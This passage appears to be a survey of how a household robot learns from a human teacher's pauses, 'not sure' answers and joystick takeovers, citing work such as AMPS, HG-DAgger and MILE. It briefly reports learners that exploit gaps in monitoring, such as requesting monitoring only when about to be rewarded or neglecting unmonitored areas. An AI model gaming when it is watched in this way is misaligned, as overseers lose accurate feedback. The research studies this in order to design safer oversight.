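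These are strong results for simulated grids, but the method is poorly suited to a robot that handles knives. In the episodes set aside for exploration, the robot repeatedly tries the unknown action to find out whether anyone will react. With *β* = 3, after the robot has left ten knives on the edge without anyone seeing, the learner still puts the chance of a response to the next one at 26%. The designer also has to specify how bad the worst outcome could be, and a value chosen for chipped plates would be far too mild for an injury.

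A real kitchen also has too many situations to list in a table, so the robot has to generalise from those the teacher saw to those they didn't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied this with a simulated plant-watering robot that used a neural network as its reward model. When only the left half of the room was monitored, the robot learned to water the plants properly in both halves, whereas a learner that recorded ⊥ as 0 neglected the unmonitored half. In another test, where asking for monitoring incurred a penalty, the zero-recording learner asked for it all the time. On the nine-square grid, recording ⊥ as 0 had produced a robot that asked only when it was about to be rewarded, so the bad habit this rule causes depends on the task.

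Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti, which the robot should not water, only in the unmonitored half. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake during a pause. If its teacher had only ever watched it put away cups, it might put a knife on the cup shelf.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models mostly predicted similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for unfamiliar ones. The robot then learned from repeated samples of ten models, using either the lowest predicted reward or the average of the lowest five. With a single reward model, the robot had watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants in the monitored half. The researchers suggest this was because the plant's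 code in the simulation was the exact opposite of a cactus's. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often and didn't neglect the familiar plants.

This kind of caution suits the kitchen better, because the robot can discover that it is unsure without first leaving a knife on the edge. But the models can only disagree about differences they can detect. If the camera can't distinguish a bread knife from a wooden spoon, all 500 models may make the same mistake.

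### What the robot should do while nobody is watching

Attention-modified policy shaping, or AMPS, uses a simpler rule based on the teacher's "good" and "bad" marks. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, had a robot like the one in the kitchen in mind. It can already put cups away, and if it looks for a faster way while it is alone, it is likely to leave broken glass all over the floor. AMPS therefore moves the experiments to times when somebody is watching:

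- While the teacher is watching, half of the robot's choices go to actions the teacher has not yet seen it take in that situation. The other half go to approved actions, meaning those with more "good" marks than "bad".
- While the teacher is not watching, the robot keeps to approved actions.
- If there is no suitable action to choose from, the robot falls back on ordinary policy shaping.

A pause under AMPS only restricts what the robot may choose. It doesn't stop the arm, and the robot keeps learning because it also learns from the task's own reward throughout.

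Faulkner and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot pushing a cup across a table to a spot at the edge. The robot earned 100 points for success, lost 1 for each ordinary push and lost 125 for pushing the cup off the table. With a simulated teacher who watched 20 of 100 episodes, AMPS earned 44% more reward over the whole run than policy shaping. The advantage shrank to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and 6% when they watched all the time, as expected of a method designed for absences. Total reward combines speed and safety, so these figures don't measure how often the robot pushed the cup off the table under each method.

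The test with a real robot was less conclusive. The analysis covered ten people. Each taught either an AMPS robot or a policy-shaping robot for 20 episodes and spent six of them behind a curtain. The AMPS robots scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.79). When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation, AMPS was further ahead, but the difference was still not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

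The fallback leaves a gap, because if the teacher has approved nothing in a situation, they have often never seen it. Policy shaping multiplies a probability based on the teacher's marks by one based on the task's reward. With no marks, the teacher's part is 0.5 for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The robot is left with ordinary trial and error, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*τ*), where *Q* is the total reward it expects and *τ*, which starts at 0.5, controls how much it experiments.

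Suppose the robot picks up its first bread knife during a pause. It has no experience with the knife, so *Q* is the same for the drawer and the edge of the counter, and the robot is equally likely to choose either. If each step subtracts 1 from the reward and the edge is one step closer, *Q* will be 1 higher for the edge than for the drawer after practice. The robot will then be e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the edge. The rule protects the cups, which the teacher has already approved, but it doesn't stop the robot from putting the knife on the edge.

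One way to fill the gap is to use approval from other situations. Sarraf and Short (2024) tried two versions of this in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*. In a new situation, one favours the action with the most approval across all other situations, and the other favours actions approved in similar ones. Both scored well above their version of AMPS, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a student project with a simulated teacher and a single cup-pushing task. Using approval from other situations can also repeat the mistake with the cacti. If the teacher has approved of setting cups, plates and pans down on the counter, that approval encourages the robot to put the bread knife there too.

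A simpler solution is for the robot to skip any item for which it has no approved action during a pause. It can leave the knife in the rack and carry on with the cups. The teacher then has one more thing to deal with later, which is a minor inconvenience in a kitchen. However, a robot already holding a hot pan would need a safe place to put it down.

AMPS also depends on information about whether the teacher is watching, and the researchers fixed the periods of attention in advance. If the kitchen teacher wanders off without pressing "pause", half the robot's choices will still be actions the teacher has never seen. A robot that uses this rule should therefore explore only when there is some sign that the teacher is there, such as a recent button press or a face turned towards the arm.

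### Pauses that depend on how the robot is doing

So far, we have assumed that a pause carries no information about the robot's work. That is right if the teacher leaves to answer the phone. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* lists similar reasons, such as other tasks, other robots to oversee, or a wish to rest. But a teacher may also leave because the robot put the last twenty cups on the shelf perfectly. They may be bored, which could be a sign that nothing is going wrong. Or they may have given up after the robot broke a third plate.

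Some indirect evidence suggests that teachers respond to progress. Luo and colleagues' operators stepped in less as their robot improved, and one of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers gave fewer rewards as the dog learned. Neither is quite the same as pressing "pause". The AMPS experiments can't show whether teachers would pause in response to progress either, because the researchers decided when each teacher would look away.

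If pauses do depend on the robot's work, the learner could use Bayes' rule to infer how well a session was going. Suppose a teacher pauses in 30% of the sessions that are going well and 10% of those that are going badly. Starting from even odds, a pause raises the probability that the session was going well to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If the teacher tends to give up and the two rates are reversed, a pause lowers it to 25%. If the learner assigns equal probability to both kinds of teacher, it stays at 50%. A pause is therefore informative only if the learner has an estimate of this particular teacher's habits, which it could form from earlier pauses and what the teacher said about the work afterwards.

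Even then, the inference is only about work the teacher saw before pressing the button, so it can't show that the robot's later actions were right. It also doesn't identify which action pleased or annoyed the teacher. A learner might use it to decide what to show the teacher first when they come back, or to suggest more practice with plates, since a wrong guess would waste only a minute or two. The learner should not use a pause to add "good" marks, approve a new action or relax its safety limits. A robot that had just broken three plates would become less cautious if it wrongly assumed that the teacher had left satisfied.

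Pauses like these can also distort the robot's estimate of its own success rate, even if it correctly ignores every unwatched action. Suppose it puts away 40 items in the first hour and gets 20 right, with the teacher watching throughout. In the second hour it gets 36 out of 40 right, but the teacher leaves after the first ten, nine of which were right, because things are going well. The teacher has seen 29 successes in 50 attempts, or 58%, while the true rate is 56 out of 80, or 70%. If the teacher instead leaves in despair, the estimate will be too high, because the later failures aren't recorded. An overestimate is more dangerous if somebody uses the success rate to decide whether the robot can work alone.

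Asking teachers why they paused is more reliable than guessing. When a teacher presses "pause", the handset could offer three optional buttons: "busy", "going well" and "not working". The learner would infer nothing about the robot's work from "busy". "Going well" would be feedback on the work the teacher had just watched, and "not working" would be a good reason to hold the arm still until the teacher came back. Designers would have to test whether teachers use the buttons as intended, since telling people what their silence meant did not improve the results in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study.

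## Telling the robot "I am not sure"

A teacher who presses "not sure" is watching the robot, unlike one who has gone to the sink, but the robot still has to work out why they pressed it. Suppose the kitchen robot shows two ways of carrying a glass dish and asks which is better. The teacher may press "not sure" because the two seem about equally good, because the robot's arm blocked the view, or because they saw everything but don't know whether hot glass will crack on a wet counter.

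| Why the teacher is unsure | What the learner should conclude | What the robot should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The options are about equally good | The difference between them matters little to this teacher | Use either, and stop asking about that difference |
| The teacher did not see enough | Nothing about the options | Show them again from a better angle |
| The teacher lacks the knowledge to judge | Nothing about the options, and another look won't help | Ask someone who knows |

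If one button covers all three reasons, the robot may replay a video to someone who has already seen it clearly, or stop asking about a difference that nobody has judged.

People hesitate for other reasons too. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) collects several from psychology and philosophy: both options may be poor, both may be attractive, or each may be better in a different way. Suppose one route to the cupboard is quick but passes close to the stove, and the other is slow but stays away from it. A teacher who can't choose may care strongly about both speed and avoiding the stove. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) therefore separates indifference, which shows where flexibility is possible, from conflict, which shows where the choice is hard.

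### Skipping the question

Most of the research on unsure responses concerns comparisons. The robot shows two motions, A and B, the teacher picks one, and the learner fits a reward function to the answers. The usual model gives the probability that the teacher picks A as:

e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

Here *R* is the total reward of each motion by the teacher's standards. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 95% if A's is higher by 3.

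In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) observed that people can tell which comparisons they find hard, and that forcing them to answer those adds noise. Their user study suggested that a robot that lets people flag hard comparisons needs to ask fewer questions and is nearly as accurate.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to each comparison. People saw a simulated car drive in two ways and said which they preferred, then which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their preference. They could answer "I don't know" to the second question.

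The model first calculates each feature's contribution by multiplying its weight in the reward by how much the two motions differ on it. The probability that the person names a feature is proportional to e^(*β* × contribution), where a higher *β* means a more reliable person. Someone guessing at random among *d* features would name each with probability 1/*d*. The model predicts "I don't know" when every feature's probability is within *ε* of 1/*d*.

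Suppose the kitchen robot asks whether the arm's speed or its distance from the stove mattered more. With two features and *ε* = 0.1, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The model predicts "I don't know" if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and an answer if they are 0.7 and 0.3. Basu and colleagues used *β* = 2.5. At that value, the probabilities fall inside the band when the two contributions differ by less than ln(0.6/0.4)/2.5, or about 0.16.

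After an "I don't know", the learner skips the update for the feature question but still uses the answer to the comparison. This wastes some information, because under the same model the response implies that the features mattered about equally. The robot does use the model to choose later questions. It estimates how likely the person is to skip each one, and favours those that should still rule out many possible reward functions.

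Basu and colleagues tested this with simulated people, seven driving features and an *ε* of 0.066 estimated from a pilot study. After 40 questions, the learner gave the true reward function a probability of 0.012 if people had to answer and 0.016 if they could skip. When the robot also took possible skips into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003, about as low as when it never asked about features. They had expected a better model of the person to help, and suspected that it worked badly with their method of scoring questions.

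### Learning from "about equal"

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) later identified a serious fault in that scoring method. It favours questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly, so a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. They proved that even a choice between two identical motions gets the highest possible score.

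They replaced the score with the expected information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. If two motions are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it, the gain is 1 bit.

They also offered simulated people an "about equal" option and learned from it. The model has a parameter *δ*, which represents the smallest difference a person can notice. The probability of each response is:

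- A: 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* + *R*(B) − *R*(A)))
- B: 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* + *R*(A) − *R*(B)))
- "About equal": (e^(2*δ*) − 1) × the probability of A × the probability of B

With *δ* = 1, the value in their simulations, the probability of "about equal" is 46% when the rewards are the same and 10% when they differ by 3. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it equally likely that either the teacher doesn't care which shelf the cups go on or one shelf has a reward higher by 3. One "about equal" answer raises the probability that the teacher doesn't care to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.10), or 82%. If the robot discards the answer, the probability stays at 50%.

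To test whether "about equal" answers help, Bıyık and colleagues ran the same learner twice with 100 simulated people. One version used these answers, and the other ignored them and removed the question from its list. Using them improved learning for a simulated car, a robot that tossed objects into baskets and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. It made very little difference in a fourth, more abstract task. The answers helped even when the learner had to estimate *δ* for each person. But the people in their user studies always had to choose one motion, so this is evidence more about the mathematics than about how teachers would use such a button.

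In the same model, the robot misjudges the teacher's preferences if one button covers different reasons for being unsure. Suppose the teacher can't see properly in 30% of comparisons, whatever the robot is showing, and presses the same button for that as for "about equal". The probability of a press becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.62 if the teacher doesn't care about the shelf, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37 if they do. After a press, the probability that the teacher doesn't care about the shelf rises from 50% to 63%. It should rise to 82% if they meant "about equal" and stay at 50% if they couldn't see.

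Separate buttons avoid this. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, showed people pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid, with "same" and "can't tell" as separate options. They recorded "same" as half a vote for each clip and dropped the "can't tell" answers, though they note that those might also hold useful information. At the least, a robot could use "can't tell" answers to learn which of its videos are hard to follow.

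Discarding a teacher's answer is riskier when the answer means that both options are bad. *B-Pref*, a set of test tasks by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), includes one simulated teacher who skips a comparison when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and another who marks similar clips as equal. On a difficult walking task, learners did better with either of these teachers than with one who always picked the better clip. But if the kitchen teacher skips the choice between two ways of holding a knife by the blade, the robot doesn't learn that both are wrong. The robot should therefore count "neither" as a "bad" for each option.

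### What a decision under uncertainty reveals

People often have to act without knowing the facts, and their choices can show what they care about. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed such choices, for example whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result.

In the kitchen, the choice might be whether to stop the arm. Let *q* be the probability of harm, given what the teacher can see. Assign a loss of *c* to a needless stop and 1 − *c* to a missed danger. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from stopping and *q*(1 − *c*) from letting the arm continue. Stopping is therefore better when *q* is greater than *c*.

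If the teacher stops the arm at a 10% chance of harm but not at 5%, *c* lies between 0.05 and 0.1, which means they consider a missed danger 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless stop. Clear cases reveal much less. Any teacher would stop a knife swinging at a child and let a cup go onto its shelf. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right decision is always certain, no method can pin down *c*, however many decisions it observes. With uncertainty, the number needed to estimate *c* to within *e*, with probability 1 − *δ* of succeeding, is at most:

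ln(2/*δ*) / (*p* × *e*)

Here *δ* is the accepted chance of failure, and *p* measures how often the person faces decisions close to their threshold. If the probabilities of harm are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

This result concerns what people choose, so the learner can't infer from it what "not sure" means. It also assumes that the learner knows *q* for each decision, which a kitchen robot could only estimate. But it suggests that when the teacher presses "not sure", the robot could usefully ask, "Should I leave it for now?" The teacher can answer that without knowing whether the glass will crack, and the robot can learn something from the answer about how much risk the teacher accepts.

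### Choosing questions the teacher can answer

Some recent methods still count "equal" as half a vote for each option. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does this but gives these answers their own weight in training. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), an AI model compares the videos and can declare a tie only when both show the same level of task completion, so that a tie stays informative.

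In a larger change, learners now use unsure responses to improve their questions. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to place each clip of behaviour on a map. Training moves two clips closer together when people say they can't compare them, and further apart when people choose easily. The robot then mostly asks about clips that are far enough apart on the map for people to give a clear answer.

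Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with a method that asks about the clips on which several reward models disagree most. People gave 100 answers in each of three training runs for a simulated walking robot. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of the other method's. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with the other method. The robot trained with CLARIFY also scored higher, 421 against 266. Three runs on one task is a small test, but the researchers found similar advantages on most of the tasks they ran with simulated teachers.

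CLARIFY assumes that when people can't compare two clips, the clips are too similar. If the kitchen teacher can't compare two ways of putting down a knife because the arm hid the blade both times, training will pull a safe placement and a dangerous one together on the map. The robot will then be less likely to ask about the difference. Only "about equal" answers should train a map like this.

Better questions can only help so much. *DAPPER* (2025) accounts for how different two behaviours must be before people can tell them apart. It learned well when this threshold was in the range the researchers had observed in people, but failed when they set it so high that few pairs were distinguishable.

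Sometimes the teacher has a good view but doesn't know what to look for. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry a cup of coffee near a laptop and a person. In some conditions, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, before asking its questions. This improved the reward it learned, and people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. One participant, though, was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over everything else, and the study had no button for saying so.

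### When the teacher is unsure whether something is safe

Suppose the robot sets a hot glass dish on a wet counter, and the teacher presses "not sure" because they don't know whether the glass will crack. A learner that discards the answer will act as if nobody had raised a doubt, so if the counter is nearer than the heatproof mat, it will put the next dish there too. Recording the answer as 0 is no better because, as with hidden rewards, 0 can be higher than the score for a safer but slower choice.

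A neutral reading is reasonable for most comparisons because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. If the robot puts the cups on the wrong shelf, somebody has to move them. The dish is different because too much caution wastes a minute, but too much confidence could leave broken glass on the floor.

The teacher's doubt is also evidence of danger, since people rarely hesitate over a cup on a shelf. Suppose 1% of the robot's new moves are dangerous, and the teacher presses "not sure" after 40% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a press raises the probability of danger to:

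(0.4 × 0.01) / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 17%

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as needless caution, Laidlaw and Russell's threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The estimated chance that the move is dangerous was below this threshold before the teacher pressed the button and is well above it afterwards.

The handset should therefore have one button for "can't choose" and another for "not sure it's safe". After the second, the robot has several cautious options:

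- It can make the present situation safer using a move the teacher has already approved, such as shifting a knife to the middle of the counter. If it has no such move, it can keep still and ask.
- It can leave similar items alone and carry on with the cups.
- It can show the teacher a recording and name the thing to check, for instance whether the blade crosses the edge. It shouldn't repeat the move to give them a better look. Merker and colleagues showed their questions in simulation because it is unsafe for a robot to carry out arbitrary motions.
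- It can ask for an answer from elsewhere if the teacher lacks the knowledge. A second person or the label on the dish may settle whether the glass is heatproof, which no number of replays will do.

The learner should record the move as "unresolved" and treat it as forbidden for now. Marking it "bad" would be simpler, but if the dish turned out to be heatproof, the teacher would have to give enough feedback to outweigh a judgement they never made.

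The main objection is that this could make the robot useless. A nervous teacher might press the button for anything unfamiliar, until the robot was allowed to handle only cups. If the teacher in the example also pressed it after 40% of safe moves, a press would carry no information, and the probability of danger would stay at 1%. The robot can check for this by recording how its unresolved cases turn out. If 50 of them have proved harmless, it can reasonably ask the teacher to review the rest in one sitting. It shouldn't clear them itself, because finding 50 cups harmless is little evidence that a knife is safe.

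### What researchers have tested

We found no study that gives teachers a "not sure it's safe" signal and tests it on a physical robot. Much of the related research doesn't let people say they are unsure. The method in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) learns from a teacher who labels each action safe or unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026), which tests whether robot arms behave safely in simulation, gave reviewers the same two choices for 240 videos, although the researchers acknowledge that brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see on video.

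Other projects remove some or all of the doubtful cases they find. For *SafeCasa* (2026), two people labelled household robot videos and could attach a note to an episode if its safety was ambiguous, if it contained more than one unsafe behaviour, or for a few other reasons. The researchers left all 80 episodes with notes out of the final set. In *WAtcher* (2026), automatic rules couldn't classify 6.8% of short stretches of robot activity, mostly grazing contacts and slow slips. An AI model reviewed the recordings and confirmed a label for 81% of these stretches, and the researchers removed the rest. Removing doubtful cases keeps the labels consistent, but a kitchen robot most needs to be careful in cases like a plate slowly slipping from its gripper.

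*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) includes a middle category, "potentially unsafe". This label is assigned by distance, for instance when the nearest obstacle is between 35 and 80 centimetres away, so it doesn't record whether a person had doubts.

The closest work on a physical robot is *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). A person watches a few runs and ends any in which they believe the robot has reached an unsafe state. The program learns to recognise similar states, and the researchers adjust its warnings to catch a chosen share of future errors. In tests on a real four-rotor drone, each warning switched the drone to a backup safety mode. The person can only end a run or let it continue, even when they are unsure. A third response, "I am not sure", could trigger the backup mode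 without recording the state as definitely unsafe. The researchers could then compare the number of accidents and needless interruptions with and without this option.

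## Taking over control and handing it back

A teacher who presses "not sure" leaves the robot to decide what happens next. If the teacher sees a movement going wrong and knows a better one, they can steer the arm themselves with the joystick. This shows the robot what to do, but the example also includes the teacher's hesitation, some clumsy steering and whatever they did to recover from the bad movement. The robot needs a record of each step to tell these apart.

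### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the robot is lowering the bread knife towards the edge of the counter while the teacher watches.

| Step | In the kitchen | What the robot should record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The teacher sees where the blade is heading | The images and arm positions from the preceding seconds |
| Deciding | The teacher judges that they can do better than the robot | The reason, which the handset can ask for afterwards |
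| Seizing control | The teacher moves the joystick | Who took over, when, and what the robot was about to do |
| Correcting | The teacher steers the knife to the drawer | Each command the arm carried out, and the one the robot would have chosen |
| Returning control | The teacher lets go | When and why the takeover ended, whether the knife was put away, and what the robot did next |

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a system that records much of this automatically. At each time step, it stores what the robot observed, the command it carried out and the command its policy proposed. It also labels the step as part of a demonstration, a takeover, the half second before a takeover, or the robot's own work.

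These records don't include the teacher's reason for taking over, which affects what the robot should learn. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish protective withdrawals from movements that get a task back on track. If the teacher steers the knife into the drawer, the robot can copy the movement. If they jerk it away from a child and hold it in the air, the robot should learn to keep away from the child, not to hold knives in the air. One takeover may contain both kinds of movement, so the robot should be able to separate them. Once the arm is safe, the teacher could give the reason by pressing "danger", "wrong" or "stuck" on the handset.

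The teacher's work must also not count as the robot's. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a grasp that starts to slip, after which a person takes over and completes the lift. A learner that credits the success to the whole attempt will reinforce the bad grasp. Gao and colleagues add that an attempt with a takeover counts as assisted, even if the robot finishes it alone. If the kitchen robot puts away 30 of 40 items by itself and six more with help, its unassisted success rate is 75%, not 90%.

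### Copying the teacher's movements

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to copy it. This approach grew out of DAgger, a 2011 method in which the robot follows its own policy and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action. A person may find that difficult, because they have to say how they would steer an arm they aren't controlling. In 2019, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, in which the expert takes control, fixes the problem and hands back. After each round, the learner adds the takeovers to its data and trains again:

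new data = old data + what the robot observed and what the teacher did during each takeover

The robot's own actions stay out of the data, including those that led to the takeover.

Ai and colleagues used this method on eight tasks, six of them with real robots. The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 attempts with corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. The operators spent 72% less time in control per attempt in the last round than in the first.

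In two simulated tasks, the researchers compared HG-DAgger with a learner that also copied the robot's own actions. Both did well at opening a fridge and picking up a radio, with success rates of 90% and 88%. At putting strawberries in a bowl, HG-DAgger succeeded 93% of the time and the other learner only 11%, probably because it had copied the robot's mistakes. But this test favours copying, because a person only chose when to intervene, and a planning program with access to the simulator's data made the corrections. In the real-world tasks, people made the corrections, but the researchers didn't test other ways of learning from them.

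Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and train a small program to adjust its commands. Ai and colleagues tried this in the same two simulated tasks, and it succeeded only 20% and 47% of the time. They suggest that some of the adjustments were too large to learn easily. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) point to a different problem, which is that the small program can see the command it is supposed to adjust. This may also have affected Ai and colleagues' test.

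If the policy commands the gripper to move 5 centimetres right and the teacher instead moves it 3 centimetres left, the adjustment is 8 centimetres to the left. A small program that learns such adjustments can cancel the policy's command exactly if it sees that command, but it must then learn the teacher's whole movement from a handful of examples, which wastes the policy's existing skill. Guo and colleagues hid the command from the program. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, better than with HG-DAgger.

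### Why a teacher steps in

HG-DAgger learns from what the teacher does during a takeover, but not from why the teacher took over at that moment. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models that decision. In the paper's example, a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to intervene if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

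In their model, the teacher compares the action *a* they would take with the actions *a*′ they expect from the robot. The probability that they take over is:

Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c*)

*Q* is the total reward that follows from an action, and E is the average over everything the teacher thinks the robot might do. The constant *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The full model also averages over the actions the teacher might choose, with more weight on better ones.

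Suppose putting the knife in the drawer is worth −1 and leaving it on the edge is worth −10, so the teacher would use the drawer. Intervening takes little effort if the teacher is holding the joystick (*c* = 1) and more if they have to take off rubber gloves first (*c* = 3).

| Chance, in the teacher's view, that the robot will use the edge | Probability of a takeover, *c* = 1 | Probability of a takeover, *c* = 3 |
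|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 20% | 79% | 12% |
| 50% | Over 99% | 93% |

The formula doesn't include the robot's real intention. If the robot is certain to use the edge but a teacher wearing gloves thinks the chance is 10%, the teacher will almost never step in. A learner that treats silence as approval would then learn that the edge is fine, even though the teacher was watching.

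MILE therefore trains two neural networks together. One represents what the teacher would do and becomes the robot's policy. The other represents what the teacher expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both to predict when the teacher took over, and also adjusts the policy to match the corrections. Moments without a takeover count as evidence too, because a teacher who knew a much better action would probably have used it. The model assumes that the teacher chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*, so the difference between two actions' *Q* values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. This means the learner doesn't need a reward function.

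Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks, where it did best or tied for best after 15 attempts with interventions. But they used their own formula to decide when the simulated teacher stepped in, which gave MILE an advantage. A test with a real arm and a human teacher is more convincing. The robot had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its starting policy couldn't do. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods that relied on copying barely improved.

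Ten people also supervised the same task, to test whether the formula could predict their takeovers. They were in control about 30–40% of the time, so always guessing "no takeover" would be right 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than both that guess and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume the teacher has an accurate picture of the robot. To help with this, they showed each participant three of the robot's attempts beforehand. Someone teaching a kitchen robot who has only seen it handle cups may have little idea what it will do with a knife.

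### What teachers do in practice

The formula also considers only the present situation, whereas people tend to step in after progress has stalled, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found. Their eight participants, all familiar with steering robots, supervised about 2,000 attempts at the three simulated tasks. The researchers used a well-trained program to estimate the value *V* of each situation, which is higher when the robot is closer to success. They measured progress as the change in value over the last *k* steps:

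*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ)

A rule that predicts a takeover when this change falls below a set threshold identified 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on how poor the latest action was. But more than four-fifths of the first rule's predictions were false alarms, so lack of progress only partly explains when people take over. The researchers didn't test MILE's formula in this comparison.

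The study is better evidence of when people help a struggling robot than of when they step in to prevent harm. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The researchers may have encouraged this if they briefed participants in those terms. The robot was also simulated, so it could not hurt anyone. In the kitchen, a robot that leaves a knife on the edge of the counter finishes quickly and seems to be making good progress, so a teacher who waits for it to get stuck would not intervene.

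The teacher's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 83.0% of takeovers, the robot approached its goal more slowly than under an expert policy, and in 30.1% it moved further away. The controls may partly explain this, since participants steered with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views and couldn't rotate the gripper. But participants also did worse during takeovers than when they demonstrated the tasks.

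Suppose the kitchen robot keeps pushing a plate against a half-open cupboard door. The teacher takes over, backs the robot away, bumps the door, opens it and puts the plate inside. A learner that copies the whole correction will also learn to back away and bump the door. One that penalizes only the last push before the takeover will miss the earlier mistake of approaching a door that wasn't fully open.

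### Sudden movements at the moment of transfer

Some of the worst movements happen during the transfer of control. A joystick that moves the arm from its current position causes little trouble, but it can't steer a hand with several fingers. To do that, operators often wear a glove that makes the robot's hand copy the shape of their own. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is open when they take over, the robot's hand springs open and drops the drill.

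*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump. To reduce it, the robot copies only how the operator's fingers move after the takeover begins. If the operator keeps still, so does the robot's hand. When the robot was holding a bread clip, this method reduced the sudden change in the hand's position by 99.8%, and the robot kept a stable grip in nearly all trials.

Another solution is for the operator to match the robot's pose before control switches. In *EgoWild2Dex* (2026), control switches only when the operator's arm and hand are close enough to the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also blends the two hand commands over two seconds. According to that paper, the movements an operator makes to match the robot's pose can end up in the training data as if they were corrections.

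Matching takes time, which is acceptable when a plate is stuck but not when a blade is swinging towards someone. On one of Ai and colleagues' robots, control passes smoothly from the policy to the operator over two seconds, so after one second the policy still supplies half of each command. The teacher therefore needs a stop button for emergencies.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

*ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. A supervisor who saw a failure coming paused the robot while an operator in a motion-capture suit matched its pose. A filter then smoothed the switch. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back before making progress. The researchers therefore divided each attempt into the robot's own work, the operator's adaptation to the robot's pose, and the recovery.

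HG-DAgger copied the adaptation along with the recovery. Its policy did worse than the starting policy on both tasks, and the robot often moved hesitantly. Ai and colleagues found the opposite. Their operators guided small replicas of the robot's arms, which is probably easier than controlling a humanoid body and two hands. Copying seems to work when the corrections are good, although the two studies also used different tasks and policies.

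ROVE learns from the same attempts by estimating the value of each situation. It subtracts 1 for every step and 500 when the robot fails alone or, if an operator takes over, at the end of the adaptation. The penalty of 500 lowers the value of everything that led up to it, including the operator's hesitation, but not the value of the recovery. The value estimate is deliberately optimistic. The learner weights errors by *τ*, a setting between 0.5 and 1, when things went better than it predicted and by 1 − *τ* when they went worse. At *τ* = 0.9, better-than-predicted results count nine times as much as worse ones, so a few clean recoveries can outweigh many clumsy ones. The learner then favours actions that led to better situations than expected.

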